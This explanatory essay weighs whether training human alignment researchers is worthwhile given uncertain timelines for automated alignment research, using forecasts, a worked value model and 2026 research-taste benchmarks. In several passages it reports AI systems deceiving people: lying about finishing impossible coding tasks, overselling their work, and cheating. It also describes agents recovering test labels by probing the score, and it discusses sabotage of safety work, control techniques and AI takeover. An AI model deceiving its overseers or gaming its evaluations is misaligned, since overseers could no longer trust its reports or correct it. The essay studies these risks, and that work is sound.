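# Trained human alignment researchers as an investment under uncertainty about automated alignment research

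## What alignment researchers do and what an automation window is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on showing that they do. It includes experiments on existing models, theoretical work on what more capable ones might do, and the assessments companies make before deploying a new model. The field is young and has few experts. AI systems now do part of the work, so it is unclear whether training people for it is still worthwhile. One answer is that it is, whatever happens. If AI becomes dangerous before it can safely help, trained people will be the only workforce available. If AI can help for many years, somebody will have to direct it and judge its output. Whether that answer is right depends on what the researchers do and how long AI might be able to do it for them.

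### From a worry to a safety judgement

One vague worry is that a model may deceive its users, and there are grounds for it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and lied about completing them in 29% of samples.

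Alignment researchers turn worries about AI into questions that experiments can answer. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a project that did this for deception and nine other failures. Claude carried out the middle part of the work. Using a model this way is recent, but the steps are the usual ones.

The researchers needed a number that stands for deception. They took public benchmarks (sets of test cases with a scoring rule, typically three to five for each failure) and asked whether some way of training could move a small model towards a perfect score. The training could not damage the model's general abilities, and Claude could not simply copy its own behaviour into the smaller model. The measure of success was the share of the gap that a method closed:

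$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that starts at 40 out of 100 and reaches 91 has gained 51 of the 60 missing points, closing 85% of the gap. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average.

In the experiment, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model and tested it. It repeated this cycle more than 150 times in one run. A second AI agent read every method before Claude ran it and enforced the rules.

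Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously co-led alignment work at OpenAI. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has passed it. A fuzzy task has no such test, and competent people may disagree about the result. Claude's loop of training and scoring is mostly crisp, but the choice of benchmarks is fuzzy because two good researchers can look at the same test cases and disagree about whether they capture what a user would mean by being deceived. Bowkis and colleagues note that some tasks look crisp but contain many small judgement calls. In automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), for example,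 these include which behaviours to look for and how to read a given transcript.

Researchers then interpret the results. A high score may mean only that the model has learned the test, so Anthropic tried the best methods on benchmarks that Claude had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations. The methods held up in these tests. Anthropic also had a model read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents at work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. These checks produce numbers, but it is unclear what the numbers imply about a model in daily use, and Anthropic's own list of doubts is fairly long. Some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, Petri only approximates real use, and nobody tested whether the gains survive heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks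 afterwards.

The last step is the safety judgement, which is whether the model is safe enough to use given all the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as the probability that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This is the fuzziest step because somebody has to judge how far the tests share their weaknesses. Suppose that five tests would each miss a deceptive model one time in five. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five tests miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the tests share a blind spot and all miss together, for instance because the model can detect when it is being tested, the probability stays at 1 in 5. Five clean results look the same in both cases, so misjudging the overlap can ruin the assessment even when every result is correct.

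In most sciences, people eventually discover such mistakes when they build on a wrong result and it fails. Alignment has less of this protection, because an over-optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate physics or biology, from conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about empirical research, because humanity has a good record of judging normal science, and less optimistic about conceptual research. The deception project is almost entirely empirical but becomes more conceptual at the end.

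Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and deciding what results mean. It is probably largely tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire through practice and contact with experts and cannot fully write down. An overseer is a person who sets the direction of AI-run research and judges its results, as Anthropic's staff did when they chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

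Newcomers often enter the field through a research fellowship, in which they spend several months on a project under an experienced mentor. Examples include MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the overseer's job changes as AI takes on more of the work. Early on, people set the targets and make most of the important fuzzy judgements. Later, AI agents propose new lines of research and draft the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body reviewing its grantees' submissions.

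Leike is not very worried about the decisions of taste in alignment research. In the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he estimates that they take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on it. That may be true, but time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter, since choosing a benchmark might take an afternoon and determines how useful the next 150 training runs are.

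### The alignment MVP and handoff

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments, as Claude did in the August project. Developers want a more capable system. In 2022 Leike proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith calls this an alignment MVP and defines it as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

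Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP looks like a better first target than directly aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He reasons that the MVP is no harder to build, so if people could align superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP and let it speed up the rest of the work. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the MVP, which could then help with what is beyond them. He allows for a case in which neither route works, because people can't build even the MVP or because the MVP can't finish the job.

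The other reason to automate alignment research is speed. Developers use AI to build better AI, and safety research will fall behind if it moves only as fast as a few humans can work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, complain that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic starts from the same concern and asks whether models, which now help develop their successors, can help alignment researchers in a similar way.

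In 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and former grantmaker who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe.

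She also thinks the plan is most likely to fail because competitive pressure leads a company to put too few of its AI workers on safety, perhaps only 100 out of the equivalent of 100,000 very smart ones. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that no company has committed to a figure.

An alignment MVP doesn't make people unnecessary. Carlsmith distinguishes it from handoff, the point at which people stop directing and checking alignment research and leave it to AI. An AI might match the best human researchers and still need human supervision for its work to be safe, and in principle this could remain true of AI well above human level. People might let the research run and step in only when they see a problem. How long to delay handoff is a tradeoff between safety and speed. According to Cotra, checking everything slows the work down, while not checking gives the AI systems the power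 to take over.

### Three cases of the automation window

The automation window is the period in which AI can do much of alignment research and is still safe to use for it, before AI able to cause catastrophe arrives. It has two ends. Call the date on which AI can safely do much of the research *t*(help), and the date on which catastrophically dangerous AI arrives *t*(danger). The length of the window is

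$$W = t_{\text{danger}} - t_{\text{help}}$$

and if this is zero or negative there is no window. Neither date is sharp. AI takes over the crisp tasks well before the fuzzy ones, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the window has already opened.

**No window** means that dangerous AI arrives before AI can safely do much alignment research. Cotra describes two ways this could happen. AI might cross some threshold of generality and become superintelligent within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Or AI might become extremely good at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research, and then happen upon a design that makes the sudden jump to superintelligence. A third possibility is that the available AI is capable but misaligned and sabotages the safety work people give it, so people would have to do that work without its help.

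Carlsmith's reasoning suggests that the third route deserves the most attention. He expects any AI able to escape human control to also be able to do top-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have an AI that can do this research for some time before any AI can escape. But they may lack a safe way to get the work out of it. Cotra is reasonably hopeful that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from AI that one doesn't fully trust, will be enough for early systems.

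Cotra's default expectation is a window of about twelve months between the automation of AI research in general and uncontrollable superintelligence. The start of this window isn't quite the same as *t*(help), but the two dates should be close because much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning research. She says a plan that relies on AI help can work only if the window lasts at least six months or a year without heroic efforts to slow down, and if people can notice that it is coming.

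In a **long window**, AI helps for many years before it becomes dangerous. Progress might level off by itself, or governments and companies might slow it down. Cotra would like the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one, with capabilities rising slowly the whole time rather than stopping completely and then jumping.

Crunch time means the last months or years before dangerous AI, when decisions about safety are urgent. Cotra uses the term for the period in which AI is rapidly accelerating AI research. A short automation window nearly coincides with crunch time. If there is no window, researchers go through crunch time without trustworthy AI help.

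### How far automation has come, and how much time is left

By December 2026, AI had taken over much of the engineering in AI research. Leike had reported in January that Claude wrote almost all of his colleagues' research code. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that in 2022 the best models could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. That rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and around twelve hours by spring 2026. People were still needed. In the first half of 2026, Cotra guessed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that AI research would stop within weeks if all human researchers and engineers stopped work.

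Informed people disagree widely about what follows. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and that people can't stop them. In an interview that month, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

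Cotra's estimate is longer. On her blog, she gave AI a couple of years to become able to continue AI research at all without human help, another couple until AI labour matters more to that research than human labour, and one more until human researchers only get in the way, which would be roughly 2031. Her forecasts have been too slow before, and The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* notes that in March 2026 she published a post admitting that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

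These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events, but experts also disagree about how quickly AI research will be automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where the experts with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to highly automated AI research and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same new data in opposite ways. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult either to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out. Anyone deciding today whether to train researchers must therefore do so without knowing which window those researchers will work in.

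## The argument that training pays whether the window is long, short or absent

One way to decide without a forecast is to look for an investment that pays under all of them, and training researchers is a natural candidate. The argument for it has four premises:

1. If there is no automation window, people will have to do the alignment research themselves, and only trained people can do it.
2. If there is a window, AI will do much of the research, and trained people will have to direct it and judge the results.
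3. The skill takes a long time to build, so nobody can produce it on demand once it becomes clear which case has arrived.
4. Training people is a better use of the money and the mentors' time than anything else they could go towards.

Premises 1 to 3 support the modest conclusion that training is never worthless, since a trained person can always do something useful that an untrained person can't. The stronger conclusion, that training is the best investment in every case, also needs premise 4. The two are easy to confuse because showing that training is useful is much easier than showing that it is better than the alternatives. A researcher who spends a day a week mentoring a newcomer gives up that day of their own research, and the newcomer's stipend could have paid for computing time or been saved.

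Premise 3 is why the decision is urgent. If training an alignment researcher took two weeks, there would be little reason to train one today as insurance, because people could wait to see whether a window opened and then train as many as they needed. How long training takes is an empirical question. People who fund training programmes have often seen newcomers do useful work within a year, but even a year is long compared with some of the forecasts.

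### When labour on a risk is worth most

Ord (2014) considered how to time this sort of work long before AI could do any of it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he asked when an hour of work on a threat to humanity's survival does the most good, and concluded that it depends on the kind of work. Research on a specific danger suffers from what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that a different risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. They would have aimed their work better if they had done it later.

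Other kinds of work gain from being done early. It helps to find out soon if a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, and a person who gets a degree early in a career has more years to use it. Ord puts work that brings in more labour in the same group, and thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also mentions serial depth, the need to do some things in a fixed order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least sure about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of stretched over a couple of years at most.

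Training is mostly the kind of work that is better done early. It improves the people who go through it, and some of them go on to train others. It also keeps much of its value when it is hard to foresee which problems will matter, because a good researcher can switch to a different one. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

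But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the field's top 100 researchers, the median was 2050. With that much time, people can spend a decade on training and growth and still have a decade or two to use the results. On Cotra's forecast of roughly 2031, they have about five years for both.

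Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that the possibility of early danger deserves more attention than its probability suggests. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of one extra month is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will do before they need the answer. If danger comes early, *x* is small and each month counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compared work for the case where AI comes soon (*S*, within twenty years) with work for the case where it comes later (*L*, in the five decades after that):

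$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *v* is the value of a little extra work now, *p* is the probability of the case, *n* is how well aimed today's work is likely to be, and *r* is the total work that people will eventually do. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So extra work on the case where AI comes soon came out about three times as valuable, even though these researchers thought that case much less likely.

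This counts only the direct value of the work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done today attracts more work, so effort on each problem grows exponentially until somebody needs the answer. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities and the ratio of the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later case by a factor of about 1.5. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and the individual estimates varied enough to reverse the result.

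Much of the value of training comes from growth, so training loses much of its advantage when there isn't time to grow. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ended in 2035, and Cotra's and Christiano's forecasts both fall within that period. Someone who accepted both papers would have invested heavily in training in 2015 and would now be moving towards direct research.

Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He lists training promising students among the actions that take years to have much effect, and thinks that people who worry about AI probably underrate these. He gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have much effect. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, the book keeps around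 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to take effect, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. These estimates are good support for considering slow investments, but they fall well short of showing that such investments are always best.

### An illustrative model

The premises are easier to test with numbers attached. The ones below are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

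A newcomer starts training today and needs 12 months. The training uses up 3.6 months of an experienced researcher's time, which is 30% of that researcher's working year. Afterwards the newcomer does unaided research until either a window opens or dangerous AI arrives. If a window opens, AI takes over that research, and the newcomer is useful only in a position as an overseer. The chance of getting one is 20%. A month of overseeing is worth three months of unaided research, because a good decision steers a lot of AI labour. The value of the training, in months of research, is

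$$V = U + (M \times p \times w) - c$$

where *U* is the months of unaided research, *M* is the months in which people still oversee the AI, *p* is the chance of a position, *w* is the worth of a month in it and *c* is the mentor cost.

| Case | Calculation | Value in months |
|---|---|---|
| No window, danger at month 36 | 24 − 3.6 | 20.4 |
| No window, danger at month 12 | 0 − 3.6 | −3.6 |
| Window from month 12, lasting 36 months | 36 × 0.2 × 3 − 3.6 | 18.0 |
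| The same window, 2% chance of a position | 36 × 0.02 × 3 − 3.6 | −1.4 |
| Window from month 12, lasting 6 months | 6 × 0.2 × 3 − 3.6 | 0.0 |

The argument is appealing because the investment is worth about the same in two different cases (20.4 and 18.0). In one, the newcomer does two years of research by hand, and in the other they may spend three years supervising AI.

The argument fails when time is very short or positions are few. Without a window, dangerous AI must be at least 15.6 months away for the newcomer's work to make up for the mentor's time. Even in the 36-month window, the newcomer's chance of getting a position must be above about 1 in 30.

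Early handoff similarly reduces the value of training, because AI may remain safe to use for years after people stop directing it. If handoff comes four months into the 36-month window, the training is worth −1.2. With a window of about twelve months, Cotra's default expectation, it is worth 3.6, provided that the newcomer is ready at the start and people keep overseeing the AI until the end.

So on these numbers, training does not produce a net gain in every case, but it could still do so on average. Suppose there is no window and dangerous AI arrives at either month 12, for a net loss of 3.6, or month 36, for a net gain of 20.4. Christiano estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If we use that as the chance of the early date, the average is two thirds of 20.4 minus a third of 3.6, or a gain of 12.4. The average is negative only if the chance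 of the early date is above 85%.

A programme could also wait a year and train people only if dangerous AI hasn't arrived. If it has arrived, the programme saves 3.6 months of mentoring. If it hasn't, the newcomer finishes at month 24 and the training is worth 8.4 months instead of 20.4. Waiting therefore risks losing 12 months to save 3.6, and makes sense only if the chance of dangerous AI arriving within the year is above about 77%.

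This assumes that every month of research is equally valuable, which may be wrong. Suppose that only work in the last six months before danger matters, because earlier experiments use models too weak to show the real problems. Then waiting a year to start training loses no useful work, since a newcomer who starts at month 12 is ready at month 24. But waiting two years loses all of it, because the newcomer is ready only at month 36, when the danger arrives. A newcomer has to start by month 18 to be ready for all six months, and nobody will know at the time that this is the deadline.

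The model leaves out the stipend, the research that people do while they train, and any harm they do later. Someone who learns alignment research can take a job making AI more capable, and the loss from training them could then be larger than the mentor's time.

### Whether researchers' efforts add up

The 24 months of unaided research count in full only if adding a researcher brings a solution closer, which isn't obvious. People who lead alignment research have tended to start their own programmes instead of joining each other's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and Paul Christiano have both worked on alignment for many years, and arguably neither has sped the other up much. Assistants can help a leader go faster, perhaps twice as fast, but four leaders don't finish one programme in a quarter of the time. If every programme takes thirty years, the first solution arrives thirty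 years after the first person started, no matter how many others have joined the field since.

The thirty-year example is deliberately simplified. Real research programmes differ in length, and nobody knows which ones are short, so having more researchers allows more attempts. If each programme independently has a 2% chance of succeeding before danger arrives, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten programmes (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33% with twenty. The second ten add less than the first ten, but they still add 15 percentage points.

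Experimental work is also easier to divide than theory. In a project like Anthropic's on deception, one person can look for flaws in a benchmark while another tries the method on a larger model. The objection is therefore strongest against training people to found new theoretical programmes and fairly weak against training them to join experimental teams. If there is no automation window, people will still need to do much of that experimental work.

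### Who gets to oversee the AI

Premise 2 depends on how human and AI effort combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it, so the total is human work plus AI work. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI and judge what it produces, so the total is closer to human understanding times AI work. If the AI contributes 100 units and people double their contribution from 1 to 2, the total rises only from 101 to 102 in the additive model, but from 100 to 200 in the multiplicative model.

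One commenter on the post describes an experience that roughly fits the multiplicative model. They find a language model useful only when they ask about something they almost know already, because they can then recognise the wrong answers, which usually come first, and quickly verify a right one.

Another commenter doubts that supervision will hold research back for long. They expect the limit to be how powerful a model people dare to use, so they would rather work on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is hard for people to check directly. Examples include monitoring a model's written reasoning and having AI systems debate each other. Better oversight would help with everybody's research problems, while expertise in one problem helps mainly with that problem.

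The reply was that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant while moving to a stronger model, and that better estimates require the fundamental research in question. The commenter answered that a safety team only needs to be equally worried by two plans. This seems right for comparing similar plans, but whether a team's worry matches the actual risk depends on how well it understands the models. The people who develop oversight methods are also alignment researchers, so the exchange is mostly about what to train people in and does little to show that training is pointless.

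The small number of overseers needed is a bigger problem for the argument. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks and the rules, but a few people can do that for a very large amount of AI work, and companies will prefer to fill those few positions with experienced researchers. If there are 100 positions and 500 trained candidates, each candidate has a 20% chance on average. With 5,000 candidates, the average chance drops to 2%, and the value of training one of them in the long-window case falls from 18.0 to −1.4.

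Even these averages overstate the value of training the last person. If companies can already fill all 100 positions with good people, candidate number 501 adds only the chance of being better than whoever they displace. When deciding whether to train one more person, *p* should be the resulting increase in the chance that somebody does the overseeing well. That increase might be close to zero if good candidates are plentiful, or much higher than the candidate's own odds would suggest if companies are leaving positions empty.

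The work that newcomers train for is also changing. In 2026, David Demitri Africa forecast how long a task AI could complete without help. In the moderate case, AI can complete tasks of about a week by mid-2027, and people can delegate open-ended experimental work to it, though not a full cycle of research. In the aggressive case, researchers mostly or entirely manage AI by then. Someone who starts a year's training in December 2026 will finish after mid-2027.

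Many of these people may never catch up because AI improves at research faster than they do. Suppose half of those who start in the next year never catch up and never get a position. The average chance of getting one then falls from 20% to 10%, and the value of training in the long-window case falls from 18.0 to 7.2, which is still positive.

Being worse than AI at research may not prevent someone from overseeing it. Carlsmith's point about supervision applies here, since an AI might match the best researchers and still need people to make sure its work is safe. An overseer who could never have designed an experiment may notice that it answers the wrong question. Somebody with very little background would probably add nothing that another AI couldn't. But newcomers can use AI to learn faster, and some will move into policy or public communication, where being behind AI at research matters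 less.

### What remains when AI overtakes the researcher

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) gives a reason to value human research that people have no hope of finishing themselves. When AI becomes able to do alignment research, somebody will have to tell it what to work on. If people have already partly developed a line of research, they can direct AI to continue it and rely less on the AI's own judgement about which directions are worth pursuing. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theory that might otherwise take decades, such as the study of what it means to be a rational agent, and less to work that could have practical uses soon.

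The argument applies even if the wait for powerful AI is short, because months of partial progress would be enough for people to write better instructions. But it requires AI that is trustworthy enough to follow them, so it has little force if there is no window.

It also requires someone with enough computing power to want the work done. A commenter on the post argues that AI workers inside a company will probably pursue only what the leadership respects, so researchers should make their agendas credible now. The commenter also expects that, for a while, companies will want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and will favour people with recognised credentials or good relations with the company. On this view, a training programme is useful partly because it gives graduates a record that gets them hired.

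Another commenter replies that company leaders won't matter much, because several companies have nearly equal models and outsiders can do the research themselves if just one of those companies sells access. But companies could keep their best models private once those models are useful for cyberattacks, or once using them earns more than selling access. A ninety-day lead could also become a very large gap in ability if progress accelerates.

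Some commenters accept the argument but dispute how large the benefit is. One guesses that short timelines still make long-term research ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from testing existing models or working on policy. The same commenter worries that a flawed theory could do harm by steering AI in the wrong direction.

Nesov's argument also supports research better than it supports training. If AI takes over the research in a year, a senior theorist will have spent that year extending a half-finished theory that the AI can continue, while someone who spent it learning the basics will probably have produced very little the AI can use. A short window is therefore a reason for mentors to spend more time on their own research and less on newcomers, which counts against premise 4.

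### Other uses of the same money and mentor time

The model subtracts 3.6 months for mentoring, which assumes that a month of the mentor's research is worth the same as a month of the trainee's. The mentor's month is probably worth more. If it is worth three times as much, the net gain in the long-window case falls from 18.0 months to 10.8, and at six times the gain disappears. Research taste varies a lot between people, so a ratio of six isn't absurd, at least between the best mentors and the average newcomer.

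*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that the field puts too little of its talent into bringing in more people. Its author, Bergal, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks many of the people whom large safety organisations now hire for technical or policy work would do more good by founding or joining organisations that build up the field. Part of the case is that if you spend a small amount of time persuading an equally able person to devote a career to the problem, you nearly double your own contribution. But this multiplier depends on how long the new person has to work, which would be only three years if dangerous AI is three years away.

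Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, there is little time to train new researchers, and good people are scarcer than funding. A later date gives growth more time to compound. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and people, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years.

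A long window gives training the most time to produce results, but it is also where premise 4 is weakest as far as money goes. If AI arrives later, it will probably also improve more slowly, which makes it more likely that people can hire safe, human-level AI researchers for an extended period. Forethought notes that hiring them could scale far better than hiring people. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without having to look for candidates. A funder who expects this might do better to save its money than to spend it on training.

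However, if premise 2 is right, all that AI labour will need overseers, and if premise 3 is right, no amount of saved money will buy them quickly. Mentors also can't save their time for later, as funders can save money. Funders could therefore reasonably hold back some of their money while mentors keep teaching, provided that the mentors' own research isn't worth too much more than their teaching. Cotra gives broadly similar advice in Wiblin's interview, where she suggests using the time before crunch time for things that inherently take long to prepare.

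### When to stop training newcomers

If a company began using an alignment MVP tomorrow, and it worked fast enough to make human research obsolete, there would be no point in running MATS next summer. If an alignment MVP is impossible, people should in principle keep training researchers until they have solved alignment or lost control. The difficult case is when an alignment MVP is possible but nobody knows how close it is. Much of the useful work then is making sure that companies build it, use it for alignment research and act on the results before they build something they can't control. Few of those tasks require someone who has just learned to run experiments.

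As a rough rule under this model, a programme should stop admitting people when AI is likely to take over their research before they finish training and their expected time as overseers is too short to make up for the mentor's time. On the illustrative numbers, the threshold for that expected time, *M* × *p*, is 1.2 months. A newcomer with a 20% chance of a position needs at least six months of human oversight to reach it, and one with a 2% chance needs five years.

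Under this rule, finishing training is easier to justify than starting it. Someone nine months into the year needs only another 0.9 months of mentoring, so a six-month window is worth 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7 for them, although it is worth nothing for a new applicant. Programmes should therefore stop admitting people well before they stop training those already enrolled. They should probably also phase out training by skill, dropping the skills needed for crisp tasks, such as writing experiment code, some time before those needed to judge a safety assessment.

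Nobody will be able to apply such a rule exactly, because Toner and colleagues are probably right that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance. A programme may therefore run too long or close too early. If it runs a year too long, it loses 3.6 months of mentor time for each person. If it closes and dangerous AI then takes three years to arrive without a window, it loses 20.4 months of research for each person. If the two mistakes are equally likely, this favours continuing for longer than feels comfortable. The advantage disappears once a month of the mentor's research is worth more than about 3.3 months of the newcomer's, because at that ratio either mistake loses the equivalent of 12 months of the newcomer's research.

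## Tests of experienced researchers against AI at choosing research

To phase out training one skill at a time, we need to know which skills AI has already taken over. In 2026 several teams measured this by giving experienced researchers and AI systems the same problems. The best models now match or beat the experts on problems where researchers get a quick and reliable score after each attempt. People still seem to be ahead when there is no such score, but they agree with each other so rarely that it is hard to say by how much.

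### Designing experiments when there is a score

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research taste separately from coding ability. They split each project between a Researcher, who chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a Coder, which wrote the code, ran it on one graphics processor (GPU) and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher was either a person or the model under test, and nobody told the Coder which.

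The eight tasks covered areas such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one task left out of the test. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, all from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good text, averaged over the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how to divide the 500 million tokens among the languages and how often to repeat the Zulu pages, and testing each decision uses up GPU time.

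The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading up on the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments. Each attempt had a budget of 40 GPU hours. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the best expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

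Suppose the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches the same score in 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, and the model's better choice of experiments saves as much time as a GPU twice as fast would.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison set a fairly high bar for the models, since each model's average over six runs had to beat the best human attempt at the task. Opus 5.5 cost $282 a run, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it took 14 months to double.

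Final scores have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's solution gets 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14. These scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Models now reach the expert's final result much sooner than the expert does, but improve on it only a little. If both trends continued for another year, the multiplier would rise to about 37 and the final score to only about 2. The multiplier matters most to someone who needs a familiar kind of result before a deadline, while the final score matters more to someone whose problem needs a better solution than any expert has found.

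We can't learn much about invention from either number. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified one.

The experts' one remaining advantage was in handling random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An overseer needs to account for this variation even if AI designs all the experiments, because otherwise they could mistake a lucky run for a real improvement.

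The models' advantage probably also depends on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with only four tasks, and 0.54 understates the model's relative performance because the experts in the comparison could see their scores. But real research rarely comes with a clean score, and researchers usually have to build their own. TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test choosing what to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of taste.

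### Alignment problems with a benchmark

Two projects at Anthropic made similar comparisons on alignment problems. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. In the main experiment, the weak model labelled, sometimes wrongly, which of two chat replies was better, and the strong model had to learn from those labels.

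The measure is again the share of a gap closed, here between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The test conditions favored the agents. The two people tuned methods that others had published, while the agents could also invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people worked 112 hours in a week, while the agents worked 800. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test set partly for practice. Some of them worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had foreseen.

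The methods also didn't always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems, and one worked on both while the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly, because they tried only one simple way of doing so.

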